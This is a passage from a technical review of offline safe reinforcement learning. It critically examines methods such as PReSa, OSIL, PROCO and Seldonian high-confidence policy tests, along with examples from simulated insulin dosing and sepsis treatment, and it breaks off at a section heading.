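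Early stops create two problems in a fixed log. RCI treats the stop as the first unsafe step, so it counts a precautionary stop as a violation even though none occurred. The stop also cuts off the rest of the episode, so the log cannot be used to tell whether the agent would have recovered. Poletti and colleagues' learner interacted with its teacher 100 times during training, which gave it chances to revise its estimate. When labels are final, the supervisor's caution becomes part of the data, and different supervisors may have labelled different episodes.

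### Labelled segments and preferences: PReSa

PReSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), the method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, also learns from final labels but doesn't need recorded rewards. It learns from pairs of short segments. For each pair, a labeller says which segment achieves more and, separately, whether each one is safe.

PReSa trains the policy directly, without a reward model, cost model or critic. It starts by cloning all the recorded behaviour, which gives a reference policy π_ref. It then scores each segment by how much more likely the new policy makes the recorded actions:

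ψ = β Σ γ^t log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ).

Safe segments should score above the average segment and unsafe ones below it. A sigmoid function turns the distance from the average into the probability of the correct safety label. Training fits the policy to the preferences as well as possible while requiring the mean of these probabilities to reach a threshold δ. With β = γ = 1 and an average score of zero, a policy that makes each action of a safe 64-step segment 5% more likely gives that segment's correct label a probability of 0.96.

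The constraint therefore measures how well the policy separates the recorded segments, and the budget affects it only through the safety labels. The paper derives these labels by scaling the budget to the segment's length. For example, if the budget for a 200-step episode is 10, the budget for a 50-step segment is 2.5. An episode made up of safe segments is within budget, but an episode within budget, such as one with a total cost of 4, can still contain an unsafe segment.

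A lemma in the paper bounds the difference between the safety score on the dataset and the expected score on new segments from the same distribution. The bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of labelled segments. The paper concludes that a policy that looks safe on the data will remain safe in deployment, but this ignores distribution shift, because the lemma only covers segments from the same source as the log and a deployed policy produces its own.

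The main experiments use 10,000 pairs per task from DSRL, with feedback generated from the true rewards and costs. The table compares PReSa with two methods that use the same feedback. BC-Safe-Seg clones the safe segments, and Safe-RLHF (CDT) learns reward and cost models, then trains a Constrained Decision Transformer. For reference, the table also includes BC-Safe, which requires the true cost of every episode.

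| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: reward / cost | Bullet: reward / cost | MetaDrive: reward / cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 of 38 |
| BC-Safe-Seg | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 21 |
| Safe-RLHF (CDT) | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 12 |
| PReSa | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 31 |

PReSa used much less information than BC-Safe but met the limit on as many tasks. Its failures were large, however, with costs of 5.9 and 4.1 times the limit on two speed-limit tasks. The paper's main results cover only ten of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and omit these two, which lowers the average Safety-Gymnasium cost from 1.23 to 0.78.

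The policies may also respond little to the budget. On the task where a drone flies in a circle, PReSa's normalised costs at budgets of 10, 20 and 40 were 1.34, 0.55 and 0.29, or about 13, 11 and 12 units of cost per episode. The reward hardly changed either. Quadrupling the budget raised the share of safe segments only from 23% to 29%, so the policy had almost the same labels to learn from at each budget.

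On the Bullet tasks, increasing the labels from 100 pairs to 2,000 lowered the mean cost from 2.01 to 0.84, but using 10,000 pairs lowered it only to 0.81. Flipping 30% of the safety labels at random raised the cost from 0.09 to 1.49 on the ball's run task and from 0.72 to 1.41 on the drone's circle task, though the cost on two other tasks stayed within the limit.

The paper also includes a small test with human feedback on two driving tasks. People judged 85% of PReSa's episodes safe, against 63% for Safe-RLHF (CDT), based on 30 episodes per method and task. A policy trained on a single overall preference, which mixed performance with safety, reached 77%. Asking about safety separately seems to have helped, but people still judged about one in seven of PReSa's episodes unsafe.

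### Fifty examples of what to avoid: OSIL

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) requires even less labelling. It starts from a large collection of successful episodes, some safe and some unsafe, and about 50 further examples labelled as dangerous. None of the episodes has recorded rewards or costs. For example, the method could use an archive of ordinary driving and a few recordings of drivers running red lights.

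OSIL trains a cost model to give the dangerous examples a higher total cost than episodes from the large collection. Some of these comparisons are wrong because the collection also contains dangerous episodes, but they are right on average. In one navigation task, the mean true cost was 248 for the dangerous examples and 130 for the collection. An additional loss trains the model to represent neighbouring steps of an episode similarly. A cost critic then learns from the model's costs, and the policy imitates the collection while avoiding actions with a high predicted cost.

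Burnwal and colleagues include a budget in their problem statement but not in their training loss. Instead, the weight on cost rises when the policy's actions look more costly than the recorded ones and falls when they look less costly. Comparisons alone could not be used to enforce a budget anyway, because adding the same amount to the cost of every step would leave all comparisons between episodes of equal length unchanged. The model can therefore rank episodes without estimating how many collisions each contains. RCI's labels do set the level of cost, because a stopped episode always counts as 1.

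Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL outperformed the best baseline by nearly 2.8 times on six DSRL tasks. They measure cost on a scale where 0 is the cost of a Constrained Decision Transformer trained with the true rewards and costs, and 1 is the highest cost of any episode. A ratio on this scale can exaggerate the difference in violations. If 0 meant 20 collisions and 1 meant 220, scores of 0.10 and 0.28 would mean 40 and 76 collisions, a ratio of 1.9.

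Matching the transformer would not guarantee safety either, because in the original DSRL results it exceeded the limit on all three navigation tasks that Burnwal and colleagues use.

OSIL depends heavily on its few examples. On one of these navigation tasks, its performance declined steadily as Burnwal and colleagues reduced the dangerous examples from 50 to 5. When they replaced 20% of the examples with ordinary episodes, OSIL still did better than the baselines, but it did worse when they replaced more.

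OSIL failed when the examples mixed different kinds of bad behaviour. Burnwal and colleagues added low-reward episodes to both the dangerous examples and the large collection. Neither OSIL nor any baseline then learned a safe policy on the two tasks they tried. Many behaviours earn a low reward, such as standing still or driving in circles, and the low-reward episodes left too few examples of actual danger. A labeller who was still available could have separated the dangerous episodes from the low-reward ones.

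## When the labels are wrong or no violation was recorded

Once the labeller has gone, every mistake in the labels stays in the data. The harm a mistake does depends partly on how far the new policy departs from the recorded behaviour.

### How coverage multiplies label error

Let ĉ(s, a) be the recorded cost of a step and c(s, a) its true cost, and let η be the average of |ĉ − c| over the data distribution μ. A policy's true cost per step, (1 − γ)J_c(π), is the sum of d_π(s, a)c(s, a) over all pairs. The error from using ĉ instead of c is therefore

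| Σ d_π (ĉ − c) | ≤ Σ (d_π / μ) μ |ĉ − c| ≤ C Σ μ |ĉ − c| = Cη,

where C is the policy's concentrability coefficient. With η = 0.02 and C = 10, the error can reach 0.2 per step, or 20 in total discounted cost at γ = 0.99.

The warehouse cart can reach this limit exactly. Suppose it makes a sharp turn on 2% of the recorded steps. Each turn scrapes a shelf and has a true cost of 1, but the log records a cost of 0. All other labels are correct, so η = 0.02. If a policy makes the turn on 20% of its steps and no other pair has a higher ratio, then C = 10. The policy's recorded cost is 0, but its true cost is 0.2 per step.

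To guarantee staying within a total budget of 10, or 0.1 per step, despite label errors, the learner has to keep the recorded cost per step below 0.1 − Cη. This limit is 0.06 at C = 2 and zero at C = 5. At C = 1, the lowest possible value, the label error is at most 0.02. Staying near the data therefore limits label error as well as estimation error.

More data reduce only the estimation error. A pessimistic margin based on the number of records does not help either, because a turn with a thousand wrong labels gets a very small margin. The learner has to limit C itself.

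Nobody can detect a consistent mistake from the labels alone because two worlds can produce the same log, as with the two aisles. The policy's true cost per step is 0 if the turn is harmless and 0.2 if the log omits its cost, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.1 in one of the two worlds. Finding η requires a second source, such as repair bills, another sensor or a written rule for checking the recorded states.

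### Training on the wrong rewards

Wrong labels sometimes do surprisingly little damage. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards. They then trained ordinary offline algorithms on the altered data, without any safety constraint.

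The table shows their scores for ATAC, an algorithm that evaluates each policy using a pessimistic value function consistent with the data. The datasets come from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots on which an expert scores about 100. The hopper and the walker must move forward, and an episode ends if they fall. The cheetah's episodes all have the same length.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
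|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper data, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the true one. They also produced safer policies, which kept the hopper up for at least 997 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with averages of 808 for the policy trained on the true reward and 457 in the recorded data.

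### How pessimism can stand in for the reward

Li and colleagues illustrate the cause with a grid world in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded episodes stop early if the agent touches lava, and otherwise run to the time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic planner trained on any of the three wrong rewards reached the key, while behaviour cloning failed.

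The planner assigns the worst-case value to anything the data do not show, including what would have happened after an episode stopped early. It therefore favours behaviour that stays within the data for a long time, and the longest episodes in this dataset are the ones that reach the key. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct.

The cart example shows why training on negated rewards can still produce careful driving. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so the worst possible value is −100. Careful driving earns 0.5 per step, which negation turns into −0.5, so driving carefully forever is worth −50. A reckless trip ends in a collision after five steps, where the log stops. Even if the reward for those five steps is zero, the unknown future after them is assigned the worst possible value, which discounts to 0.99⁵ × (−100), or about −95. Since −50 is higher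 than −95, the learner still drives carefully.

The pessimistic learner implicitly solves a CMDP in which it maximises the recorded reward, even where that reward is wrong, under the constraint that it never takes a state-action pair with μ(s, a) = 0. The proof uses all reward functions that agree with the recorded one on the data, including those that are very low elsewhere. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as any covered policy under every one of these functions. One of them is the recorded reward minus a large λ for each step outside the data, which is the Lagrangian of the constrained problem.

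Li and colleagues' theorem adds the assumptions that the data cover an optimal policy and have a "positive bias", which means that any policy that stays within the data and nearly maximises the wrong reward also has a nearly optimal true return. Under these assumptions, the learned policy is close to optimal and has a small probability of leaving the data. Both this probability and the shortfall from the optimal return shrink with more data and more pessimism.

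Data from an optimal policy satisfy the bias condition, because a learner can stay within the data only by acting optimally. Data from a poor policy can also satisfy it if bad episodes end early. But data from an expert who occasionally takes a very bad action can violate the condition, since a learner with the wrong reward may choose that action every time. Li and colleagues estimate the bias by training on the wrong rewards and measuring the true return of the resulting policies, which requires new trials and the correct reward.

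Their experiments also kept information about the tasks beyond what was in the wrong rewards. Episodes ended when a robot fell, and Li and colleagues removed the falls from the data when they trained on wrong rewards. For a set of robot-arm tasks, they marked the moment of success as the end of the episode. They note that the data would generally have no positive bias without this marker. They also chose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and wrong reward by running up to four candidates in the simulator and keeping the one with the best true score.

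The way a log records stops therefore affects learning. Many algorithms give an episode marked as finished a future value of zero instead of the worst possible value. Li and colleagues warn that a learner could then stay "within the data" by falling. Deleting the falls made little difference to ATAC when it had the true reward, but lowered the score of conservative Q-learning, another popular method, from 81 to 2 on the medium walker data.

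### When broader data make wrong labels worse

The table also shows where the effect fails. Training on the cheetah's expert data gives a score of 93 even with negated rewards. Adding episodes from a mediocre controller lowers that score to 41 but hardly changes the score with the true reward. The two hopper datasets show the same pattern. The medium-replay data, which come from many different policies, raise the score with the true reward from 85 to 102 but lower the score with negated rewards from 92 to 48.

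The labels have little influence when the data are narrow, because the learner has few behaviors to choose from if it stays within the data. More varied data give it more options, and it uses the labels to choose among them. If the cart's log also contains long episodes of standing still, standing still is worth 0 under negated rewards, which is better than careful driving at −50.

This is consistent with the bound Cη. Broader data lower the C of any given policy that was poorly covered before, which helps when the labels are correct. But they also make new policies available to the learner, and incorrect labels can make an unsafe one look safe. If the log contains no sharp turns, any policy that makes them has an infinite C, and a pessimistic learner rejects it. Once sharp turns with a false cost of 0 make up 2% of the log, the same policy has C = 10 and a low recorded cost, so the learner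 may accept it.

Narrow data have the opposite weakness. Li and colleagues caution that if the recorded behaviour is biased in a harmful direction, even the correct reward will not produce good behaviour, and relabelling cannot easily fix the problem.

### Is safe data enough?

Li and colleagues also conclude that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a pessimistic learner will with high probability visit only safe states, whatever the reward labels are. The learner needs no cost critic or multiplier.

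The survival instinct protects against wrong rewards but not against wrong safety labels. Li and colleagues suggest filtering out unsafe states, which requires correct cost labels. If the cart has no rear sensor, its rear collisions pass the filter, and the survival instinct then keeps the cart within behaviour that includes those collisions.

They tested the idea on 16 Safety-Gymnasium datasets from DSRL. They deleted every step with a recorded cost, then trained ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, on the remaining steps with the true reward. ATAC met the cost limit on nine tasks (one of them exactly at the limit) and PSPI on six. In the original DSRL results, the best method other than cloning, chosen separately for each task, met it on seven. On the four circle tasks, ATAC's costs were 2.8 to 6.0 times the limit.

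These results fall well short of visiting "only safe states". The limit was a total cost of 34.29 per episode, which corresponds to the average of DSRL's three budgets. In one of the tasks that ATAC passed, where a car drives to a goal, its normalised cost was 0.99, or about 34 per episode.

### Safe states with no way out

Data without violations can still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose the cart drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs one metre to stop. At 0.6 metres from a shelf it has not hit anything, so its cost is 0, but no action it takes can prevent the collision. If a supervisor lifts the cart off the floor at that moment, the log ends with a state that has the same cost as a safe one.

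Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible. A state is feasible if at least one policy can start there and never violate the constraint. (A feasible policy, by contrast, is one whose expected cost is within the budget.) Let h(s) be −1 in a safe state and 1 in an unsafe one. The feasibility value of a state is the worst h that the best policy would encounter:

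V(s) = min over π of the maximum over t of h(s_t).

The state is feasible if V(s) ≤ 0. A learner can estimate this value by repeating the update

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V(s′) },

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the lowest Q available there. With γ = 0.9, a collision has a value of 1, a state that leads unavoidably to it in one step has 0.8, and a state two steps before it has 0.62. The value stays positive up to six steps ahead, and a larger γ extends the warning further.

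FISOR, the diffusion-based method from the DSRL comparison, uses these values to divide the recorded states into feasible and infeasible ones. In feasible states, its policy maximises reward among actions that maintain feasibility. In infeasible states, the policy tries to reduce violations. If the log contains no violations, h is −1 everywhere, so the update gives every state a value of −1. FISOR then treats every state as feasible and maximises reward in all of them.

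### How PROCO invents the missing violations

PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues, supplies the missing information in four steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the state variables and a written safety rule, and writes a program that labels each state as safe or unsafe. Its instructions ask it to be slightly stricter than the rule.
2. Seven neural networks learn from the safe log to predict the next state. PROCO keeps the best five as its dynamics model.
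3. Starting from recorded states, the current policy takes actions with some added noise, and the dynamics model predicts the outcome. PROCO keeps the simulated episodes that contain a violation according to the program and discards the others.
4. An existing method such as FISOR learns its feasibility values from the relabelled log and the simulated violations together. It still learns rewards and actions only from the log.

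PROCO tests the program before using it. The program should flag all of 100 known unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If it fails, the language model gets the results and rewrites the program, up to ten times. In one task, the rule forbade coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first program used 0.3 metres for hazards and flagged 2% of the safe log. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. PROCO accepted the third, which used 0.45 metres.

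The extra strictness shortens the simulation. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the cart at 0.6 metres is three or four steps from colliding. A program that flags everything within half a metre flags the next state, so the dynamics model only has to be accurate for one step. Xue and colleagues simulated only one step in their main experiments.

They tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using DSRL data with all unsafe records removed, and counted a policy as safe if its average total cost was at most 10. The table shows average reward and cost for three methods, with cost scaled so that 1 is the limit. LSPC-O is the latent-action method from the DSRL comparison, which used data with violations and looser limits. CAPS trains several policies at once and switches between them according to the cost limit.

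| Base method | Alone: reward / cost | Tasks within the limit | With PROCO: reward / cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| LSPC-O | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 |

FISOR alone had an average total cost of about 107 per episode, compared with 6 when PROCO supplied the violations. Even with a tenth of the original unsafe data restored, FISOR's cost was still about seven times the limit.

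FISOR lost most of its reward when PROCO was added. On the four tasks where a robot has to press buttons, its reward was between −0.03 and 0.08, so those robots achieved almost nothing. On two of the speed-limit tasks, it kept about half its original reward.

### Where PROCO can go wrong

Most of the improvement comes from the new labels. When Xue and colleagues left out the simulation and only relabelled the log with the program, FISOR's cost fell from 10.70 to 1.27. Adding the simulation lowered it further, to 0.60. PROCO therefore largely reintroduces a labeller, consisting of a written rule and a language model that can apply it to old records.

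This labeller can make systematic mistakes. A program that misses 5% of unsafe states has a 0.6% chance of passing the test on 100 unsafe samples, but one that misses 1% has a 37% chance. These figures assume that the samples resemble the violations the new policy would cause. If no program passes after ten attempts, PROCO uses the best one anyway. Without any such testing, the average cost was 1.45, and without the instruction to be strict it was 1.51. The average cost also varied with the language model, from 0.60 to 0.97 across three models.

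As tested, the method also used some violations, through the 100 samples, although none of them entered the training data. A user with no examples of danger cannot run that part of the test.

Some labeling errors come from incomplete records. For a walking robot with a speed limit, the log recorded speed only at the end of each step, but the limit applied during the step. A program that followed the rule with a 5% safety margin still missed 2% of the unsafe samples, and with a 10% margin it missed 1%. If the danger cannot be detected from the recorded variables, no program can label it. PROCO also does not work with camera images, because current models cannot write an accurate enough cost function for them.

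By contrast, the program produces false alarms by design. It mislabels up to 30% of the safe log as unsafe, so η can be as high as 0.3. These errors make the inferred cost too high, so, as in RLSF, they reduce reward but do not endanger safety.

The dynamics model also adds error, because it learns only from safe steps and has to predict what happens beyond them. Simulating five steps instead of one raised the average cost from 0.60 to 4.41. All the failures were in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, and the five speed-limit tasks stayed within the limit.

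Xue and colleagues prove that if the base method classifies a recorded state as infeasible, adding PROCO never reclassifies it as feasible, however inaccurate the dynamics model is. This guarantee is weak when the log is entirely safe, because the base method then classifies no state as infeasible. Their stronger theorem, that PROCO identifies every infeasible state, requires the true dynamics to be among the models' predictions.

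### Reconciling the two results

Li and colleagues state that safe data are enough for a pessimistic learner, yet every method that Xue and colleagues tried on safe data alone exceeded the limit on most tasks. This is partly because the learners are pessimistic in different ways. Li and colleagues' theorem concerns a learner that avoids leaving the data at any later time. No recorded step follows the cart's position 0.6 metres from the shelf, so such a learner assigns a low value to that position and to the moves that led there. FISOR and cloning instead favour actions that resemble the recorded ones in each state. The move that took the cart to 0.6 metres is a recorded action, so they do not discourage it. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of cloning.

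Xue and colleagues did not test ATAC or PSPI, but the two papers share twelve navigation tasks. The averages below come from both papers' published results, converted to total cost per episode.

| Method, trained on safe data | Reward | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.52 | 118 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.22 | 42 |
| ATAC | 0.22 | 36 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.09 | 8 |

The comparison is rough because each team filtered the data and chose settings in its own way. Still, ATAC's cost is less than a third of FISOR's, which fits the theory, though it is only slightly lower than cloning's. ATAC's lowest average cost on any task was about 17, so it would have exceeded the limit of 10 on all twelve.

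Even if the theorem is correct, ATAC can fall short of its guarantee, because the theorem relies on a sharp boundary between what the data cover and what they do not. In a continuous task, almost every state is new, and a neural network gives similar values to similar states, so its values for positions just inside and just outside the braking distance are probably close. PROCO places an explicit label near that boundary, which works better in these experiments but requires someone to know the rule.

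### Proofs about corrupted data

Research on corruption-robust offline learning asks how well any method can do if an adversary has tampered with the log. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assume an adversary who sees the whole clean dataset and may change up to a fraction ε of its episodes in any way, including their rewards and transitions. This is much harsher than the random label flips in RCI's test. (The section on certifying training data deals with noise in preference labels used to select data.)

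They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, of which only s matter. For data that cover an optimal policy, the loss in return is at most of the order

H³ √(sκε),

where H is the episode length and κ measures coverage in a similar way to C. An earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues (2021) has d in place of s. With 1,000 features of which ten matter, the new bound is ten times lower. Tran and colleagues obtain it by making the value of a whole policy pessimistic, because a separate margin for each state-action pair becomes far too large when there are more features than episodes.

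Without corruption, their bound shrinks to zero as the number of episodes grows, but halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. With corruption, the term containing ε doesn't go away with more data, and neither does the label error Cη, but better coverage lowers both.

The bound is informative only for very small ε. If each step earns at most 1, no policy can lose more than H. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for H = 10, s = 5 and κ = 2, the bound falls below H only when fewer than about one episode in 100,000 is corrupt. The statistically optimal method for the algorithm's regression step has a squared error that grows with ε, but it is impractical to run. A practical method has a squared error that grows with √ε. If 1% of the records are corrupt, these terms are 0.01 for the optimal method and 0.1 for the practical one.

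These results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that any error is unavoidable. The sharp-turn example does prove that some error in cost estimates is unavoidable, because hiding the cost of 2% of the recorded steps makes every estimate wrong by at least 0.1 in one of the two worlds. In general, the worst-case error in estimating a fixed policy's cost can be as large as Cη/2, even with unlimited data.

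## Testing a policy on old data: insulin dosing and sepsis

Suppose every cost label is correct and an offline method has produced a policy. The log can then be reused to test that policy before anyone deploys it. The test works on any finished policy, so it does not need the assumptions about value functions in PDOCRL's theorem. But it does need records in which the old behaviour resembles the new policy's. A simulated study of insulin dosing had many such records, while research on sepsis had very few.

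### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling estimates the cost of a new policy π from episodes that the behaviour policy π_b produced. Each episode gets a weight, which is a product over its steps:

w = Π π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t).

The estimated cost of π is the average of w_i Z_i over all n episodes, where Z_i is the total recorded cost of episode i.

Suppose the warehouse cart's drivers take a shortcut on 10% of trips, at an average cost of 12, and take the usual route on the rest, at an average cost of 2. A new policy would take the shortcut half the time. Shortcut trips then get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the others get 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The estimate is 0.1 × 5 × 12 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 2 ≈ 7, which is the new policy's true average cost.

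Used directly on costs, this estimator can fail dangerously. If no recorded episode resembles the new policy, every weight is zero and so is the estimated cost. It is safer to estimate how far episodes stay below the highest possible cost, Z_max, by giving each one the score

X_i = w_i (1 − Z_i / Z_max).

Missing evidence now lowers the policy's average score. A policy that always takes the untried aisle B scores zero, so it cannot pass.

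### Candidate, test and refusal

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use importance sampling in an algorithm that returns either a policy or the answer "No Solution Found". Their version guarantees a minimum return. With the scores above, the same procedure enforces a cost budget:

1. Set aside four-fifths of the episodes for the test.
2. Search the remaining fifth for one candidate policy that should perform well and pass.
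3. From the test episodes, compute a lower bound L on the candidate's expected score.
4. Return the candidate if Z_max (1 − L) ≤ b, and refuse otherwise.

Because of the split, only one candidate is evaluated on the test data. This avoids the problem from the DSRL section, where testing many unsafe candidates made it likely that at least one would look safe.

The bound comes from a companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). It caps every score at a value M, so that a few enormous weights cannot dominate. If Ȳ is the average of the capped scores and V their sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected score is no lower than

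L = Ȳ − √(2V log(2/δ) / n) − 7M log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Capping can only lower the average, so it errs on the safe side. A small part of the test data determines M, and the bound uses only the rest.

For example, suppose drivers turn left at a junction on half their trips, and the candidate always turns left. Every trip with a left turn costs 5, Z_max is 100, the budget is 10 and δ = 0.05. The trips with a left turn score 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 and the others score 0, for an average of 0.95. With 1,000 test trips and M = 2, L is 0.85 and the upper limit on cost is 14.9, which is over the budget, so the algorithm does not return the candidate. With 10,000 trips the upper limit falls to 7.8, and the algorithm returns the candidate.

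The guarantee is

Pr( the algorithm returns a policy π with J_c(π) > b ) ≤ δ,

where the probability refers to the random draw of the log. A refusal never counts as an error. This means δ does not limit the share of returned policies that are unsafe. If 1,000 warehouses ran the algorithm at δ = 0.05 and none of their candidates met the budget, up to 50 of them on average would still receive a policy, and all of those policies would be unsafe.

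The chance of an error can also grow with repeated use. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of at least one error over any number of rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ for k rounds. At δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one error in ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

The guarantee requires independent episodes, correct costs, known probabilities for the recorded actions, and an environment that stays the same after deployment. On a standard simulated task, driving a car out of a valley, Thomas and colleagues used the exact bound to find an improved policy with 900 episodes. With an approximate bound based on bootstrapping, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, they needed as few as 50. In their experiments, the share of wrongly approved policies stayed below 0.6%, where up to 5% was permitted.

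### Insulin dosing

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extended the approach to other kinds of harm. The user supplies a measure g that is positive when a solution is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

Pr( g(solution) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a cost budget, g is J_c(π) − b. Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, or "quasi-Seldonian" if the guarantee relies on an approximation. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* page reports a machine-checked proof, published in 2022, of some safety components in Seldonian reinforcement learning.

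Their medical experiment concerns the insulin that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. A simple formula sets the dose:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR.

CF and CR are set for each patient. For a 60-gram meal, the second term is 6 units at CR = 10 and about 7.1 units at CR = 8.5. A CR of 8.5 often caused dangerously low blood sugar in the simulated patient used in the main experiment.

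The patient came from a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each simulated day had three meals of random size at random times. A physician's initial range was 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and each day in the log used a new random pair from this range. The algorithm then considered 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original.

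The experiment measured harm by assigning a cost of (108 − g)²/1623 to every minute with blood glucose g below 108 mg/dL and averaging over the day. The cost is 0.2 for a minute at 90 mg/dL and 1.8 for a minute at 54 mg/dL. The constraint required each narrower range to have an expected cost no higher than that of the physician's range, with δ = 0.05.

This algorithm tests all 27 candidates on the same days instead of splitting the data. It divides the permitted error among the candidates and the baseline, which leaves about 0.18% for each bound. The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because its bounds use Student's t-test, which assumes that averages are normally distributed.

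In 200 trials, the constrained algorithm sometimes proposed new settings after a month of data and always did after about 180 days. It never made low blood sugar worse. Zero failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. A comparison algorithm without the constraint always proposed new settings, and with less than about 75 days of data it often made low blood sugar worse, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues obtained similar results for ten simulated adults.

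Two features of the design made the test easy. First, a whole day's dosing depends on one pair of settings, so each day involves one probability ratio instead of a product over many steps. The basic weight is 4 if the day's settings fall within a candidate's range and 0 otherwise, so about 19 of the first 75 days are relevant to each candidate. Second, the settings varied at random. Thomas and colleagues describe this as essential, because a log with only one pair of settings cannot be used to evaluate any other pair.

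### Why long horizons defeat the test

If the policy makes a new decision at every step, the ratios multiply. Suppose the cart passes several junctions in a row. The drivers turn left at each one half the time, independently of their earlier turns, while the candidate always turns left. The ratio is 2 at each junction where the driver turned left and 0 where the driver turned right, so a single right turn gives the whole trip a weight of zero. The costs, budget and δ are the same as before, and M equals the largest weight.

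| Junctions | Weight of a matching trip | Share of trips that match | Test trips needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 3,300 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 32 | 93,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 3.1 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 3.1 billion |

The candidate is equally safe in every row, with a cost of half the budget, and the drivers make each of its moves half the time. With 20 junctions and 80,000 recorded trips, there is a 93% chance that no trip matches the candidate at every junction.

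The density ratios in PDOCRL do not grow this way. If the routes rejoin after every junction, each left turn is twice as frequent under the policy as in the data, so C stays at 2 however many junctions there are. This works because PDOCRL assumes that what happens next depends only on the cart's present state, so it can combine the first half of one trip with the second half of another. That assumption is reasonable for a cart on a map, but much less so for a patient whose record omits part of the illness.

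### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors often disagree about the right doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used offline reinforcement learning on intensive-care records to recommend doses.

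They trained their system, the AI Clinician, on records of 17,083 admissions to one Boston teaching hospital and tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. For each patient they took up to 72 hours of data in four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm grouped 48 variables, including vital signs and laboratory results, into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with γ = 0.99 and no separate cost. As a safety measure, they excluded rarely observed transitions so that the system would choose among treatments that doctors gave fairly often.

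Komorowski and colleagues estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment on the test records. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's recommendations. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. It would also have given less fluid on average than the doctors did.

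These values are easier to judge as death rates. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a conversion for a death rate m and an average stay of T steps:

value ≈ γ^T (100(1 − m) − 100m).

With T = 14, about the average in the training data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the 16.4% in the test records. The AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%. Even without discounting, 84.5 would mean a death rate below 8%, less than half the actual rate. Better dosing alone might conceivably save that many patients, but a flaw in the estimate seems more likely.

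### How few patients count

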